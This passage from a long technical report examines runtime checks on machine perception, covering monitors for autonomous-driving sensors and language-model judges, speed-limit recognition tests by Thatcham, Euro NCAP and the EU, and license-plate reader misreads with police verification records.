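False alarms were rare. The lidar check produced none until the random noise in the positions exceeded about 0.3 meters, and the history check's false alarm rate stayed below 0.5 percent. The two checks took 12 and 5 milliseconds on average on a desktop processor. They took 18 and 13 milliseconds on a low-power processor of the kind that manufacturers can certify for safety functions. A car typically has 50 to 100 milliseconds per cycle, so the monitor is fast enough to run continuously.

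The lidar check caught only about 90 percent of even large position errors, both at a simulated intersection and on real lidar recordings from the nuScenes driving dataset, because the lists it checked included objects hidden from the lidar. Buerkle and colleagues expect a higher rate when the list comes from the car's own sensors. But any increase would come partly from hidden objects being missing from the list, and those objects would still be just as dangerous.

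Occlusion can also make a correct reading look wrong. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (2020) estimates an object's type from its size, and sets a maximum plausible speed of 20 m/s for anything less than 2 meters long and wide, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. If a truck hides most of a car on a motorway, the visible part may be 1.5 meters long and moving at 30 m/s. The check would give this correct reading a low plausibility.

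### Working out which sensor is wrong

A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2021) adapts a method from the 1960s for finding faulty processors in a computer. It uses a graph in which each node is a module, such as the camera's object detector, and each edge is a test of whether two modules agree.

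Suppose a car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and a pedestrian is standing in front of it.

| Sensors that miss the pedestrian | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Camera | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Lidar | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Radar | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Lidar and radar | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
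| All three | Agree | Agree | Agree |

If at most one of the three sensors is wrong, the pattern of test results identifies it. But the results are the same when only the camera misses the pedestrian as when only the camera detects her. If only the camera detects her, a program that assumes a single fault would wrongly identify the camera as faulty. When all three sensors miss her, the results are the same as when all three work.

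In general, a graph with $n$ modules can guarantee the identification of at most $\kappa$ simultaneous faults, where

$$\kappa \le \frac{n-1}{2}.$$

Three or four modules therefore allow one fault, and five allow two. At least $\kappa$ other modules must also test each module, and the tests must be spread widely enough across the graph.

Comparing successive moments adds nodes without adding sensors, because each node represents a module at one moment. Antonante and colleagues used four modules: the three sensors' detectors and a program that fuses their results. Connecting two successive moments raised the number of identifiable faults from one to two. But a camera that misses the same pedestrian at both moments already counts as two faults.

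Antonante and colleagues tested the method in a simulator with Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. In 20 runs with an overturned truck blocking the lane, Apollo failed to detect the truck 14 times and crashed each of those times. They report that their monitor would have prevented nearly all of these crashes, with an average warning of about four seconds. In clear weather by day with no other traffic, every serious alarm was correct. With traffic, 5 percent of serious alarms were false. In rain, 8.5 percent were false, partly because Apollo mistook wet road for obstacles. These percentages are shares of the alarms, so they don't show how many dangerous errors the monitor missed.

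Identifying the faulty module was harder. When the researchers corrupted the satellite positioning, the software that estimates the car's position also failed. This created two faults in a graph that could identify only one. The monitor correctly identified both 46 percent of the time when it compared two moments, and never when it used only one moment.

### Later experiments with unreliable tests

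The first version treated every failed test as proof of a fault, although tests can be wrong. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) added a version that learns from examples how often each test misses a fault or raises a false alarm, then infers the most probable combination of faults. They applied 18 tests to Apollo, covering missed or falsely detected objects, wrong positions and wrong classes for each of the six pairs of modules. The ten simulated scenarios included a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked truck.

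With data from a single moment, the learned version was right about 85 percent of the faults it reported and found 67 percent of those that occurred. A much simpler rule, raising an alarm whenever any test failed, was better at deciding only whether anything was wrong. It was correct 89 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the learned version, which sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. An engineer who has to find the cause of a fault probably needs the more elaborate method, but a car that only has to decide whether to slow down may not.

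In another scenario, a deer crossed the road, and the radar detected it but the camera did not. The monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision, and the car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. Then the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The lidar and the camera both missed it, so their readings agreed and the alarm wrongly stopped until the radar detected the deer again. In ten repetitions at different times of day and in different weather, the monitor raised no false alarms.

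The early warning would have been enough if the car had acted on it at once, but a system that waited for the warning to persist might have dismissed it. Antonante and colleagues suggest that the test could take into account that an object is probably still there after it leaves one sensor's view.

### Two perception systems side by side

Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, built a check called a function monitor for a car with separate camera and lidar perception. It works as follows:

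1. It calculates a zone around the car from the car's speed, steering angle and size, and ignores objects outside it.
2. It discards readings that are too old, since the two sensors run at different rates.
3. It compares the class, distance, width and height of the remaining objects from both sensors.
4. If an object has no counterpart within set tolerances, it reports an inconsistency, which should make the car switch to a more cautious mode.

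If both lists are empty, the monitor reports that they are consistent.

The researchers tried this on a stationary one-eighth-scale model car, with a wooden figure as the pedestrian. When only the lidar detected the figure, the monitor reported an inconsistency if the figure was inside the zone and ignored the figure if it was outside. When both sensors detected a traffic light, the monitor reported agreement. It worked as designed in all three scenes, but three scenes are too few to estimate a detection rate or a false alarm rate. No scene included an object inside the zone that both sensors missed.

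The two systems were also only partly independent. Both used the same type of detector, YOLO Nano, and apparently took their distances from the same lidar measurements. An error in those measurements could shift an object by the same amount in both lists.

### Making the main system supply evidence

In *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues require the main perception system to supply evidence for its interpretation, instead of building a second system to check it. With each planned action, the main system must submit a certificate containing lidar points grouped into objects. The sensor digitally signs each point, so the main system can't add points the sensor didn't record. A small program then checks the certificate. Engineers would have to trust only this program, which is much easier to verify than a neural network.

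The program applies five tests:

- Neighboring points in an object must be close together.
- They must move at compatible speeds.
- Every cell of a grid covering the view ahead must contain at least one point.
- Points labeled as ground must be at ground level.
- No object may be within the distance the car needs to stop.

Together, the first two tests should prevent the main system from merging a pedestrian with a parked car. The third prevents it from leaving out an obstacle, because that would create a hole in the grid that only the obstacle's points could fill.

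Guajardo and colleagues simulated four situations, including a crossing bicycle modeled on the fatal Uber collision of 2018. In one frame shown from that test, the main system had grouped the points correctly, and the monitor called for braking because the bicycle was too close. This demonstrates the stopping rule more than the perception tests. The researchers give no detection or false alarm rates. The perception tests don't yet allow for sensor noise, and they can't detect when the main system splits one object into several. An object at a steep angle to the lidar can also wrongly fail the perception tests, because neighboring points on it may be far apart.

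The grid test can't reveal the certificate's gap behind a parked van. The van's own points fill the cells in that part of the view, so the certificate is complete, but it shows only that the space up to the van is clear, not whether anyone is behind it.

### A second model as judge

A language model can compare readings that have no fixed format, such as written descriptions. One method has a vision-language model describe the same picture several times and rejects the description if the versions contradict each other. The idea is that details the model makes up tend to vary more between versions than details visible in the picture.

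*Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues, 2026) tested a consistency check on 1,000 daytime street pictures from nuScenes. The open model LLaVA listed the road users and traffic lights in each picture five times. GPT-4o judged whether each of the other four lists supported the first, and the check accepted the first list if the average score was above one half.

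| First list | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 57 | 633 |
| Wrong | 5 | 305 |

The check caught 98 percent of the wrong lists, but it also rejected 92 percent of the correct ones. In total it discarded 94 percent of the lists, and the share that were wrong fell from 31 percent before the check to 8 percent among those it accepted. A second run gave almost the same result. Each model response took about six seconds, far too long for a moving car.

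Even these figures are doubtful, because the study also reports that LLaVA matched the human labels perfectly on only 7.8 percent of the pictures, which doesn't fit with 690 correct lists out of 1,000. The study may have used a looser definition of a correct list for this test. LLaVA and GPT-4o are also old models, so newer ones might contradict themselves less.

Repetition is a poor way to detect omissions. If a model overlooks a half-hidden pedestrian in all five lists, comparing the lists won't reveal the error. All three models in the study overlooked objects more often than they invented them. LLaVA made 2,862 omissions and 1,418 inventions, and GPT-4o made 2,123 omissions and 154 inventions.

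### Comparing a car's reasoning with its path

Some driving models output their reasoning as text before they plan a path, so a judge can compare the text with the path. If the text calls for a lane change to the left but the path goes straight, something is wrong. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested this comparison on Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from NVIDIA, using 150 simulated situations.

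The researchers first checked by hand whether the reasoning was usable. It was unusable in 50 of the 150 cases, including 43 where it relied on something the pictures didn't support, such as a vehicle ahead that was really in the next lane. They tested the judges only on the other 100 cases, although a car on the road would have no human to do this sorting.

In 26 of those 100 cases, the path did not match the reasoning. The judges received the text, the path, and the path's distance from the center of the lane according to a detailed map. Without that distance, a judge can mistake an ordinary bend in the road for a change of direction. In one case, the text described a small move to the left, but the path ended 6.6 meters to the right of the car's original heading because the road curved right. Relative to the lane, the car had moved left.

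| Judge | Mismatches caught (of 26) | Matching paths flagged (of 74) | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) | Safe paths flagged (of 91) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 7 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 7 | 21 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 7 | 32 |
| Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 7 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 without lane data | 18 | 15 | 5 | 28 |

Lane data helped every judge, and the small Qwen model with lane data did better overall than Opus without it. This supports the theoretical point that a check improves most when it receives information the reader didn't use, or didn't use well.

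The comparison is less impressive as a safety alarm. Opus flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths but also 20 percent of the safe ones. Alpamayo plans ten times a second, so a car with that false-alarm rate would get about two false alarms every second. Ordinary driving might produce fewer, since Yu and colleagues chose varied and often difficult scenes. Two simpler safety monitors that ignored the reasoning flagged at most 4 of the 9 unsafe paths.

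The two unsafe paths that no judge flagged matched their reasoning, as did five of the 15 unsafe paths in a separate set from hazardous scenes. Even a perfect judge of consistency would accept these paths. The same could happen when a model fails to detect a pedestrian, since its reasoning may call for driving on and its path may do so.

### When the same obstacle or training misleads both

A camera, a lidar and a radar on the same car can fail for different reasons in fog or at night, but they view the street from nearly the same place, so a parked van can block all three at once. *Safe Perception* (2022) describes a lidar monitor that caught most of the objects a lidar-based detector missed. The few objects that remained undetected were all heavily occluded. The paper classes them as irrelevant to safety because they weren't directly in the car's way, but a pedestrian behind a van can be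 in the way a second later.

Models can also share a mistake when the view is clear, in which case a test comparing them passes. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone calculated how much the guarantees for their Apollo system depend on the reliability of such tests. The graph can identify up to five simultaneous faults if every test fails whenever there is a fault. That number falls to three if a test might pass when all the faults it covers occur together, and to zero if a test might pass whenever there is any fault.

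Similarly, two judges in the driving study, Qwen and DeepSeek, both sometimes took slight acceleration to mean that the car was closing the gap to the one ahead, even though the models come from different companies. Neither had been given the distance between the cars, so using one to check the other would not have supplied it.

Data from another viewpoint or moment helps more than adding another model. A roadside camera might have a clear view behind a van, and a tracker can keep a record of a pedestrian who walked behind it. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* adds the limit that the system's confidence that an object exists should not rise while no sensor is detecting it. But if the pedestrian was already behind the van when the car arrived, the tracker has no earlier detection to use, and the car can only treat the hidden space as possibly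 occupied and slow down.

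## Road tests of cars that read speed limits

Most new cars in Europe already have intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which takes speed limits from two sources. A camera near the rear-view mirror reads the signs, and satellite positioning locates the car on a stored map that has a limit for each road. The Car Expert's *What is Intelligent Speed Assist and can you turn it off?* explains that the car compares the two before choosing a limit. If the driver exceeds it, the car usually sounds a warning or flashes the limit on the dashboard, and some cars also stiffen the accelerator pedal.

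When the camera and the map disagree, for example because a new roadworks limit is not yet on the map, the car needs a rule for choosing between them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which sets the technical requirements for intelligent speed assistance (ISA), states that a numerical sign on the road should always take precedence over other information in the car. This rule makes sense for roadworks, but a car that follows it strictly will also let a misread sign override a correct map.

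The EU has required intelligent speed assistance (ISA) on all new cars since July 2024. Britain had no such requirement at the time, according to RAC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance mandatory on all new cars from Sunday 7 July*, but almost every new car sold there has the feature.

### What the EU regulation tests

The regulation has separate tests for single signs and for long drives. For single signs, testers choose at least three different speed limit signs whose positions are not in the car's map, so the car can't get the limits from the map. The car must display each limit within two seconds of passing the sign.

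The long drive covers 400 km of public roads. Urban roads, non-urban roads and motorways (or similar roads) each make up at least a quarter of the route. The car must find the correct limit for at least 90 percent of the total distance and at least 80 percent of the distance on each type of road.

These requirements exclude signs that are significantly damaged or even partly covered by foliage, snow or dirt, as well as weather such as fog or heavy rain. In principle, a car could misread every sign partly covered by dirt and still get approval. According to one of the regulation's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that give the reasons for a law, damaged signs and bad weather can leave the system with ambiguous information. The driver therefore remains responsible, and the system is only a "best-effort" aid.

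The regulation does cover some situations in which the car shouldn't present a limit as certain. If something covers the camera itself more than temporarily, the car must show a failure warning. In some cases where the car can't determine a limit, it may display an assumed one, but only with a question mark beside it.

### Accuracy by distance and at each change of limit

In 2026, the British vehicle testing organization Thatcham Research published results for three cars that it had driven just over 4,500 miles. It scored them by distance, as the regulation does, and by how often they displayed the correct limit when the limit changed. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives both scores for each car.

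| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

The scores differ because a short stretch of road adds little to the score by distance but counts as much as a long one in the score by changes of limit. Suppose a 100 km route has 50 km of motorway, 25 km of country road and 25 km of town streets, with 20 changes of limit. Ten of the changes are in town, where five stretches are 4 km long and five are 1 km long, perhaps past schools. A car that displays the wrong limit only on the five short stretches is wrong for 5 km. By distance, it scores 95 percent overall and 80 percent in town, just enough to pass the EU test. But it is right at only 15 of the 20 changes, or 75 percent.

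The score by distance can also be lower than the score at changes. If the car's only mistake is at the start of a 30 km stretch of motorway, it scores 95 percent at changes but 70 percent by distance.

The Auto Express headline that cars fail to read signs "25% of the time" overstates the result. The MG was wrong at about a quarter of the speed limit changes, but over less than a tenth of the distance. If every error began at a change, the MG's errors lasted about a third as long as an average stretch between changes, and the Tesla's about an eighth. The Tesla may have corrected itself sooner, or its errors may have fallen on shorter stretches.

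Neither score measures the size of the errors. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham, told Auto Express that the Tesla's wrong limits were usually 10 mph too high or too low, while the BMW's were much further off. The BMW made the fewest errors, but they included some of the strangest, which are the easiest for a plausibility check to catch.

Three cars are a small sample. According to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, Thatcham considers the three cars' systems representative of 10 percent of those in new cars.

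### Three checks on a displayed limit

All three cars sometimes displayed limits that don't exist on British roads, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Thatcham observed multiple instances, but the published results don't include a count.

Some of these numbers may have been on real signs that didn't apply to the road. OKDIARIO's *Why does the speed limit recognition in your car keep getting it* describes a Citroën that kept displaying 5 mph for more than three miles after leaving a parking lot. Auto.cz's *Auta chybují ve čtení rychlostních limitů až v čtvrtině případů* reports that early systems read stickers on trailers and advertisements on billboards. In such cases, the car can show the wrong limit even though the camera read the number correctly and nothing covered a sign.

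Al-Ani wants cars to filter out values that a country doesn't use, as Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, reports. To see how far this would help, consider a car that applies three checks in turn:

- **Legal values:** the reading must be 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph.
- **Type of road:** on a street in a town or village, the reading must be no higher than 50.
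- **Size of change:** the reading must be within 20 mph of the previous limit.

The thresholds in the last two checks are invented. Every row below is for a street in a town or village, with speeds in mph.

| Previous limit | True limit now | Reading | Legal values | Type of road | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 5 | Reject | | |
| 30 | 30 | 100 | Reject | | |
| 30 | 20 | 70 | Accept | Reject | |
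| 20 | 30 | 50 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| 40 | 30 | 50 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 60 | 30 | 50 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 60 | 30 | 30 | Accept | Accept | Reject |

Checking readings against a list of legal limits rejects hardly any correct readings on public roads. The list has to change when the car enters a country that uses km/h, where 100 is an ordinary limit. The check would reject all the impossible limits that Thatcham saw, but few 10 mph errors like the Tesla's, because a legal limit plus or minus 10 is usually another legal limit.

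The road type rules out the 70, provided the map lists it correctly. Like the logic-based rules for city speeds, this check can't reject a wrong limit that is normal for the area.

The size of the change is the least reliable of the three. The last two rows describe a car entering a village from a 60 mph road. The check accepts the misread 50, because it is closer to the old limit, and rejects the correct 30. If the car keeps the old limit after rejecting the 30, it displays 60 in the village. If the check allowed changes of up to 30 mph, it would accept the correct reading, but it would also accept the 50 that the car misread after a 20 zone.

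A 30 misread as 50 passes all three checks in two of the rows because 50 is a normal limit on some town streets. To catch this error, the car needs information about that street, such as its limit on the map or a record of other cars' readings there.

A car can read a sign correctly and still display the wrong limit. In July 2026, the Belgian group Johanna.be, which campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, drove about 400 km using Tesla's FSD, a driver-assistance system that can do most of the driving under supervision. The screen showed that the software had recognized 30 km/h signs, but the displayed limit was often 50, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). The car exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches tested around Brussels, averaging 44 km/h. The cause is unclear,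 and Tesla did not respond to questions from Reuters. An outdated map entry that overrode the camera would produce this pattern, and so would a fault in how the software applies signs to roads. Comparing the recognized sign with the displayed limit would have revealed the conflict.

### Tests with covered signs

Thatcham's published results don't report how many errors came from obscured signs. Al-Ani mentioned poorer map data in the countryside and difficulty with LED signs as other causes of the Tesla's errors.

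An older experiment did use covered signs. For *Analysis of Market-Ready Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Cars* (2021), Babić, Babić and colleagues put up four speed limit signs and three no-overtaking signs on a university campus in Zagreb. They drove 17 production cars past them, once with the signs unaltered and once with each of eight alterations. In three of these, black paper covered half of each sign. In others, the researchers covered the red border, hid the last digit, added graffiti or made small changes to the symbols, such as making a 60 look like an 80.

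Over all nine rounds, the cars recognized 21.2 percent of the signs correctly, misread 6.4 percent and gave no reading for the other 72.5 percent. The unaltered signs account for a large share of the correct readings. Subtracting them leaves roughly these figures:

| Signs | Correct | No reading | Misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| All altered signs | 15% | 79% | 6.5% |

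The alterations mostly left the cars without a reading, and the share of signs they misread rose only slightly. But when the cars did give a reading, it was wrong about 31 percent of the time for altered signs, compared with about 6 percent for unaltered signs. Some alterations made a sign look like a different one, as with the 60 that looked like an 80, so the 31 percent figure doesn't measure the effect of mud or leaves. Some cars also couldn't recognize no-overtaking signs at all, which accounts for many of the missing readings even when nothing covered the sign.

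All three checks have trouble with missing readings, because they only start when the camera reports something new. If leaves hide the 30 sign at the entrance to a village, the car may go on displaying 60. A map can help, and so can a check that also compares the old limit with the type of road when the car enters the village. The maps were probably of little use on the Zagreb campus, since the researchers had put up the signs for the test.

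One car misread an unaltered 90 sign as 30. Both are legal limits in Croatia, so checking the reading against a list of legal limits would not have caught the error. Each car made only one pass per round, in sunny weather. The cars date from 2014 to 2020, so current cars may do better.

### What Euro NCAP and the IIHS measure

Euro NCAP, which awards safety ratings to new cars in Europe, changed its road test in 2026. The previous route was only 100 km long. Autocar notes that Euro NCAP had rated the speed assistance in the MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series, which includes the i5, as "adequate". Thatcham later found that the MG got more than twice as many speed limit changes wrong as the i5.

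The new route is at least 2,000 km long and crosses three to five countries. Test cars carry lidar, radar and cameras to establish the true limits, according to Euro NCAP's *On-road driving*. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) then calculates two scores:

$$K_{\rm distance} = \frac{D_{\rm correct}}{D_{\rm total}}, \qquad K_{\rm event} = \frac{E_{\rm correct}}{E_{\rm total}}.$$

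$D$ is distance and $E$ is a number of events. An event occurs when the true or displayed limit changes, or when the car ignores certain signs that don't apply to it. If a car on a 30 mph street briefly displays 100, the distance score hardly changes, but the false display counts as an event.

At least 60 percent of the route in each country is highway and no more than 10 percent is urban. The event score therefore matters especially in towns, where a car could do badly without lowering its distance score much. Each score is worth two points, and the distance score must exceed 80 percent. The protocol gives the event threshold as "80 -10%", which seems to mean 70 percent, whereas the draft by Euro NCAP (2024) required 80. On Thatcham's figures, the MG would pass at 70 percent but not at 80.

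The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organization funded by insurers, is preparing a much narrower test. Its draft *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (June 2026) specifies a closed track in daylight, with a clean windshield and no rain, snow or fog. A car passes two signs, the second with a lower limit, and testers record whether it detects and displays them. In other runs, they drive 5 to 9, 10 to 14 and at least 15 mph above limits of 25 and 45 mph to see how the car warns the driver. The IIHS has not yet decided how to rate the results.

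| | EU regulation | Euro NCAP | IIHS draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Public roads, plus tests of single signs | Public roads | Closed track |
| Accuracy by distance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accuracy at changes over a long drive | No | Yes | No |
| Dedicated test with an obscured sign | No | No | No |

Cars in Euro NCAP's test will probably pass some obscured signs by chance over 2,000 km, but the protocol doesn't score them separately. The IIHS draft excludes bad weather and includes no obscured signs, so it can show whether a car warns a speeding driver in good conditions, but not how well the car reads a sign with snow on it.

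### What errors cost

Euro NCAP considers it dangerous for a car to overestimate a speed limit and frustrating for it to underestimate one. This is fair for cars that only display the limit and warn the driver. But if the cruise control follows the displayed limit, an error in either direction can be dangerous. Thatcham warns that an implausible reading can then make the car brake or accelerate harshly.

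The EU regulation caps deceleration at 3 m/s² for systems that hold a car to the speed limit. Even at that rate, a car going 30 mph that accepts a reading of 5 mph would slow to that speed in less than four seconds, possibly with another car close behind. The driver can override the system by pressing the accelerator harder, but has to react in time.

Euro NCAP encourages manufacturers to link cruise control to the displayed speed limit by offering eight points for it, twice as many as for accuracy. The manufacturer may choose whether the driver has to confirm each new speed. In the McAfee demonstration with the taped sign, the car adopted the false limit only after the driver operated the cruise control lever. A system without confirmation would lack even that safeguard.

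Less dramatic errors can still make drivers turn the system off. On a journey with 20 changes of limit, the MG would be wrong at about five of them and the BMW at about two. Al-Ani says such errors are why people switch ISA off, and he suggests a minimum of 90 percent accuracy at changes, which only the BMW reached. Thatcham's published results don't measure how many drivers switch it off. National Highways' *Influencing the uptake of in-vehicle safety technologies and quantifying impacts* also finds that some drivers disable safety systems they consider intrusive, though this finding concerns vehicle technologies in general.

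Drivers who switch ISA off because it gives too many false warnings also lose its correct ones. Field studies cited by the IIHS found significantly less speeding among drivers who used such systems. The EU regulation requires the system to come back on every time the car starts. Auto.cz reports that manufacturers have responded with shortcuts for turning it off again, such as holding down a steering-wheel button in some Fords, Kias and BMWs.

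## Operating records of plate readers and traffic cameras

A license plate reader is a camera with software that turns a picture of a plate into a string of characters. Police use these readers to find stolen cars and people wanted for crimes. Officers are usually supposed to check a reading before they stop a car, so police records show how well human checks catch machine vision errors.

### How a reading becomes an alert

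The Independent Institute, an American think tank, and the Seattle Office of Inspector General's *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (2023) describe much the same steps:

1. The camera takes pictures of a passing vehicle, and the software finds the plate in them.
2. Character recognition turns the plate into a string such as 5SOW350.
3. The system stores the string with the time and place. Some systems, like the one described by the City of San Diego (2025), may also record the car's make, model and color.
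4. The software compares the string with a hot list, which contains plates linked to stolen cars, other crimes or missing people.
5. If the string matches an entry, police get an alert.

In 2021 and 2022, the readers on Seattle's patrol cars read about 10.5 million plates and produced about 10,400 alerts, or one per thousand plates. Officers logged 1,924 misreads, about one for every five alerts. The true number is probably higher, because officers didn't always log misreads.

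Most misreads match nothing on the hot list, so they cause no alert. The British consumer organization Which? quotes an estimate of 97 percent accuracy for plate readers. At that rate, Seattle's readers would have misread about 314,000 plates in the two years, more than 160 times as many as officers logged. The rest would have been stored in the database under a wrong number, and nobody would have had a reason to check them.

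Even a correctly read plate can be wrongly matched to the hot list. Schneier, in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, quotes a journalist whom police in Minnesota stopped in a Range Rover with the plate 34 10 DTM. The stolen plate was 34 03 DTM, but the hot list entry was 34 DTM, without the small middle digits. A representative of Flock Safety, the leading American supplier of plate readers, said the system would have raised an alert even if the 10 had been full size. Police sometimes know only part of a plate, so they want alerts for partial matches.

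The Institute for Justice, an American law firm that is challenging two cities' camera networks in court, reports in its review *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) that dirt and plate holders can hide part of a character. In a 2024 South Carolina case, the sheriff's office blamed a tinted plate cover for the error. Which? adds that the car in front can hide a plate, and that cameras mounted high or angled downward misread plates more often. Plate readers also confuse similar characters, such as 0 and O or 2 and 7, even on clean plates. American plates have no check digit, so nothing in the misread string reveals the error.

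Adding a stroke to a character can cause a misreading just as hiding one can. Which? describes a British driver who received nine parking charges because someone had put two strips of black tape on the L of another car's plate to make it an E. As with McAfee's speed limit sign, the tape produced an ordinary reading. Looking up the altered number in a registry would not have caught the error, because it was the British driver's real number.

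### Alerts in Roseville

Police in Roseville, California, reviewed 1,427 Flock alerts from 2023 and 2024 about stolen or felony vehicles. The cameras had misread the plate in 1,011 of them (71 percent), and the other 416 were correct. The department said none of the misreads led to a stop or an arrest.

The department requires the following steps before a stop. The second column gives the errors that each step could stop in principle.

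| Required step | Errors it could stop |
|---|---|
| A dispatcher compares the picture of the plate with the number on the hot list | Misreads, if the picture is legible |
| The dispatcher asks the agency that listed the plate whether it is still wanted | Outdated entries |
| Officers search the area where the camera photographed the car | None, but they need to find the car for the next step |
| An officer reads the plate on the car itself | Misreads that the picture didn't reveal |
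| The officer reads the number out to the dispatcher | Slips by the officer |
| The department confirms that there is still an active criminal violation linked to the vehicle | Entries that have become outdated since the first inquiry |

The dispatcher and the officer catch misreads by reading the plate again, without having to judge whether the first reading is plausible. This is a strong consistency check because the second look at the plate provides new evidence, and the officer has a closer view than the camera had.

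None of the 1,011 misreads led to a wrongful stop, but the misreads weren't independent, because the cameras misread one resident's plate over and over. If they had been independent, the record would suggest a failure rate below about 0.3 percent. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* reports that the cameras read an 8 as a 9, while Carscoops' *This California City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong* reports that they read a 9 as an 8. Officers learned to ignore alerts for that plate. If somebody stole the car, a possibility Jalopnik raises, the camera would presumably misread the plate again and officers would ignore the alert.

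Flock attributes the high share of misreads to the way Roseville uses the cameras. They photograph only the backs of vehicles, at the city's request, and are mounted higher and farther from traffic than Flock recommends. The hardware is also older. Jalopnik objects that Flock installs and maintains its equipment and could have replaced the cameras.

Seattle's much lower share of misreads fits Flock's explanation, since it suggests 71 percent isn't normal for plate readers. But Seattle mounted its readers on patrol cars and used a different hot list, so the comparison can't show how much the placement mattered. Moving a few of Roseville's cameras closer to the road would be a better test.

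Flock has at various times claimed 93 to 99 percent accuracy across all plates, while Roseville's figure covers only alerts. Both can be true because most alerts can be wrong when the targets are rare, as in the earlier seat belt example.

### Wrongful stops elsewhere

The Institute for Justice searched media reports and court records for cases in which fixed plate readers led police to the wrong person. It left out traffic cameras, toll cameras and readers mounted on police cars. When it published the review on July 1, 2026, it had found 27 cases since 2018. Its list now has 37 entries, of which 36 are individual cases and one is Roseville's review.

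Machine misreads caused about a third of the original 27 cases. In the others, people made the mistake, for example by entering a wrong number or misinterpreting the data. In nearly two thirds of all the cases, officers pointed guns at someone before they realized the error.

These cases don't show how often wrongful stops occur. A stop gets onto the list only if a journalist reports it or it reaches a court, and a driver held at gunpoint is more likely to attract attention than one who drives away after two minutes. The institute thinks the list is an undercount. It found only one place, Oak Park, Illinois, that regularly publishes reports of such errors. In a typical period there, at least a third of stops after a Flock alert ended with police releasing the driver because of problems with the data.

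One case on the list clearly involves partial occlusion. In April 2021, dirt on Jason Burkleo's plate led a reader in Atherton, California, to read each H as an M, and the result matched a stolen car. According to his lawsuit, officers followed him for several minutes without comparing his plate with the alert, then ordered him out at gunpoint and handcuffed him. The Almanac's *Atherton officer involved in the arrest of M-A student* (2024) reports that the officers denied the allegations and the case ended in a $45,000 settlement. A plausibility check would have accepted the misread plate, because M is as ordinary on a plate as H. The officers might have caught the error by reading the plate from their patrol car.

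Officers usually check a plate reader's alert before acting on it. The Seattle Office of Inspector General examined 89 reports of incidents involving the city's plate readers and found that officers had followed the verification policy in 82. In four of the other seven, it found no evidence that officers had checked before acting. In two, officers took no action, and in one, an emergency left no time to check. The review covered only incidents that led to a written report, which may not be typical of all alerts.

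Jalopnik lists six states that require police to verify a plate reading before a stop: Kentucky, New Hampshire, Montana, Oregon, Virginia and Washington. California has no such law, but some of its police departments, such as Roseville's, have their own rules.

### When the car contradicts the alert

In some cases the car itself was evidence against the alert. *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (Sessions, 2014), a federal appeals court opinion, describes one such case from 2009. At night, a reader on a patrol car misread Denise Green's plate, 5SOW350, as 5SOW750. The picture was too blurred for the officer to read. He gave the number to a dispatcher, who confirmed that 5SOW750 was wanted and said it belonged to a gray GMC truck.

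Green was driving a burgundy Lexus, and the sergeant who stopped her knew about the mismatch. He had seen that the first three characters of her plate matched, but he never read the whole plate, even when he was right behind her at a red light. At least four officers drew their weapons, and the sergeant handcuffed her. He had the full number checked only afterwards.

The dispatcher's check couldn't have caught the misread. The alert meant that the misread number was on the hot list, so looking up the same number again would nearly always confirm the match. The check can catch outdated entries, but only looking at the plate again provides evidence of its actual number.

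The city argued that the mismatch pointed to a different crime, because thieves put stolen plates on other cars. In August and September 2025, for example, Los Angeles police recovered 337 stolen vehicles and found 24 stolen plates on cars that nobody had reported stolen, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026). A check that rejected every alert with the wrong make or color would probably miss many such cases.

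A misread could explain the mismatch as well as a stolen plate could, and reading all seven characters would have shown which it was. Sessions wrote that the mismatch arguably called for further investigation. The court ruled that a jury could find for Green, and it sent the case back without deciding whether the stop was lawful.

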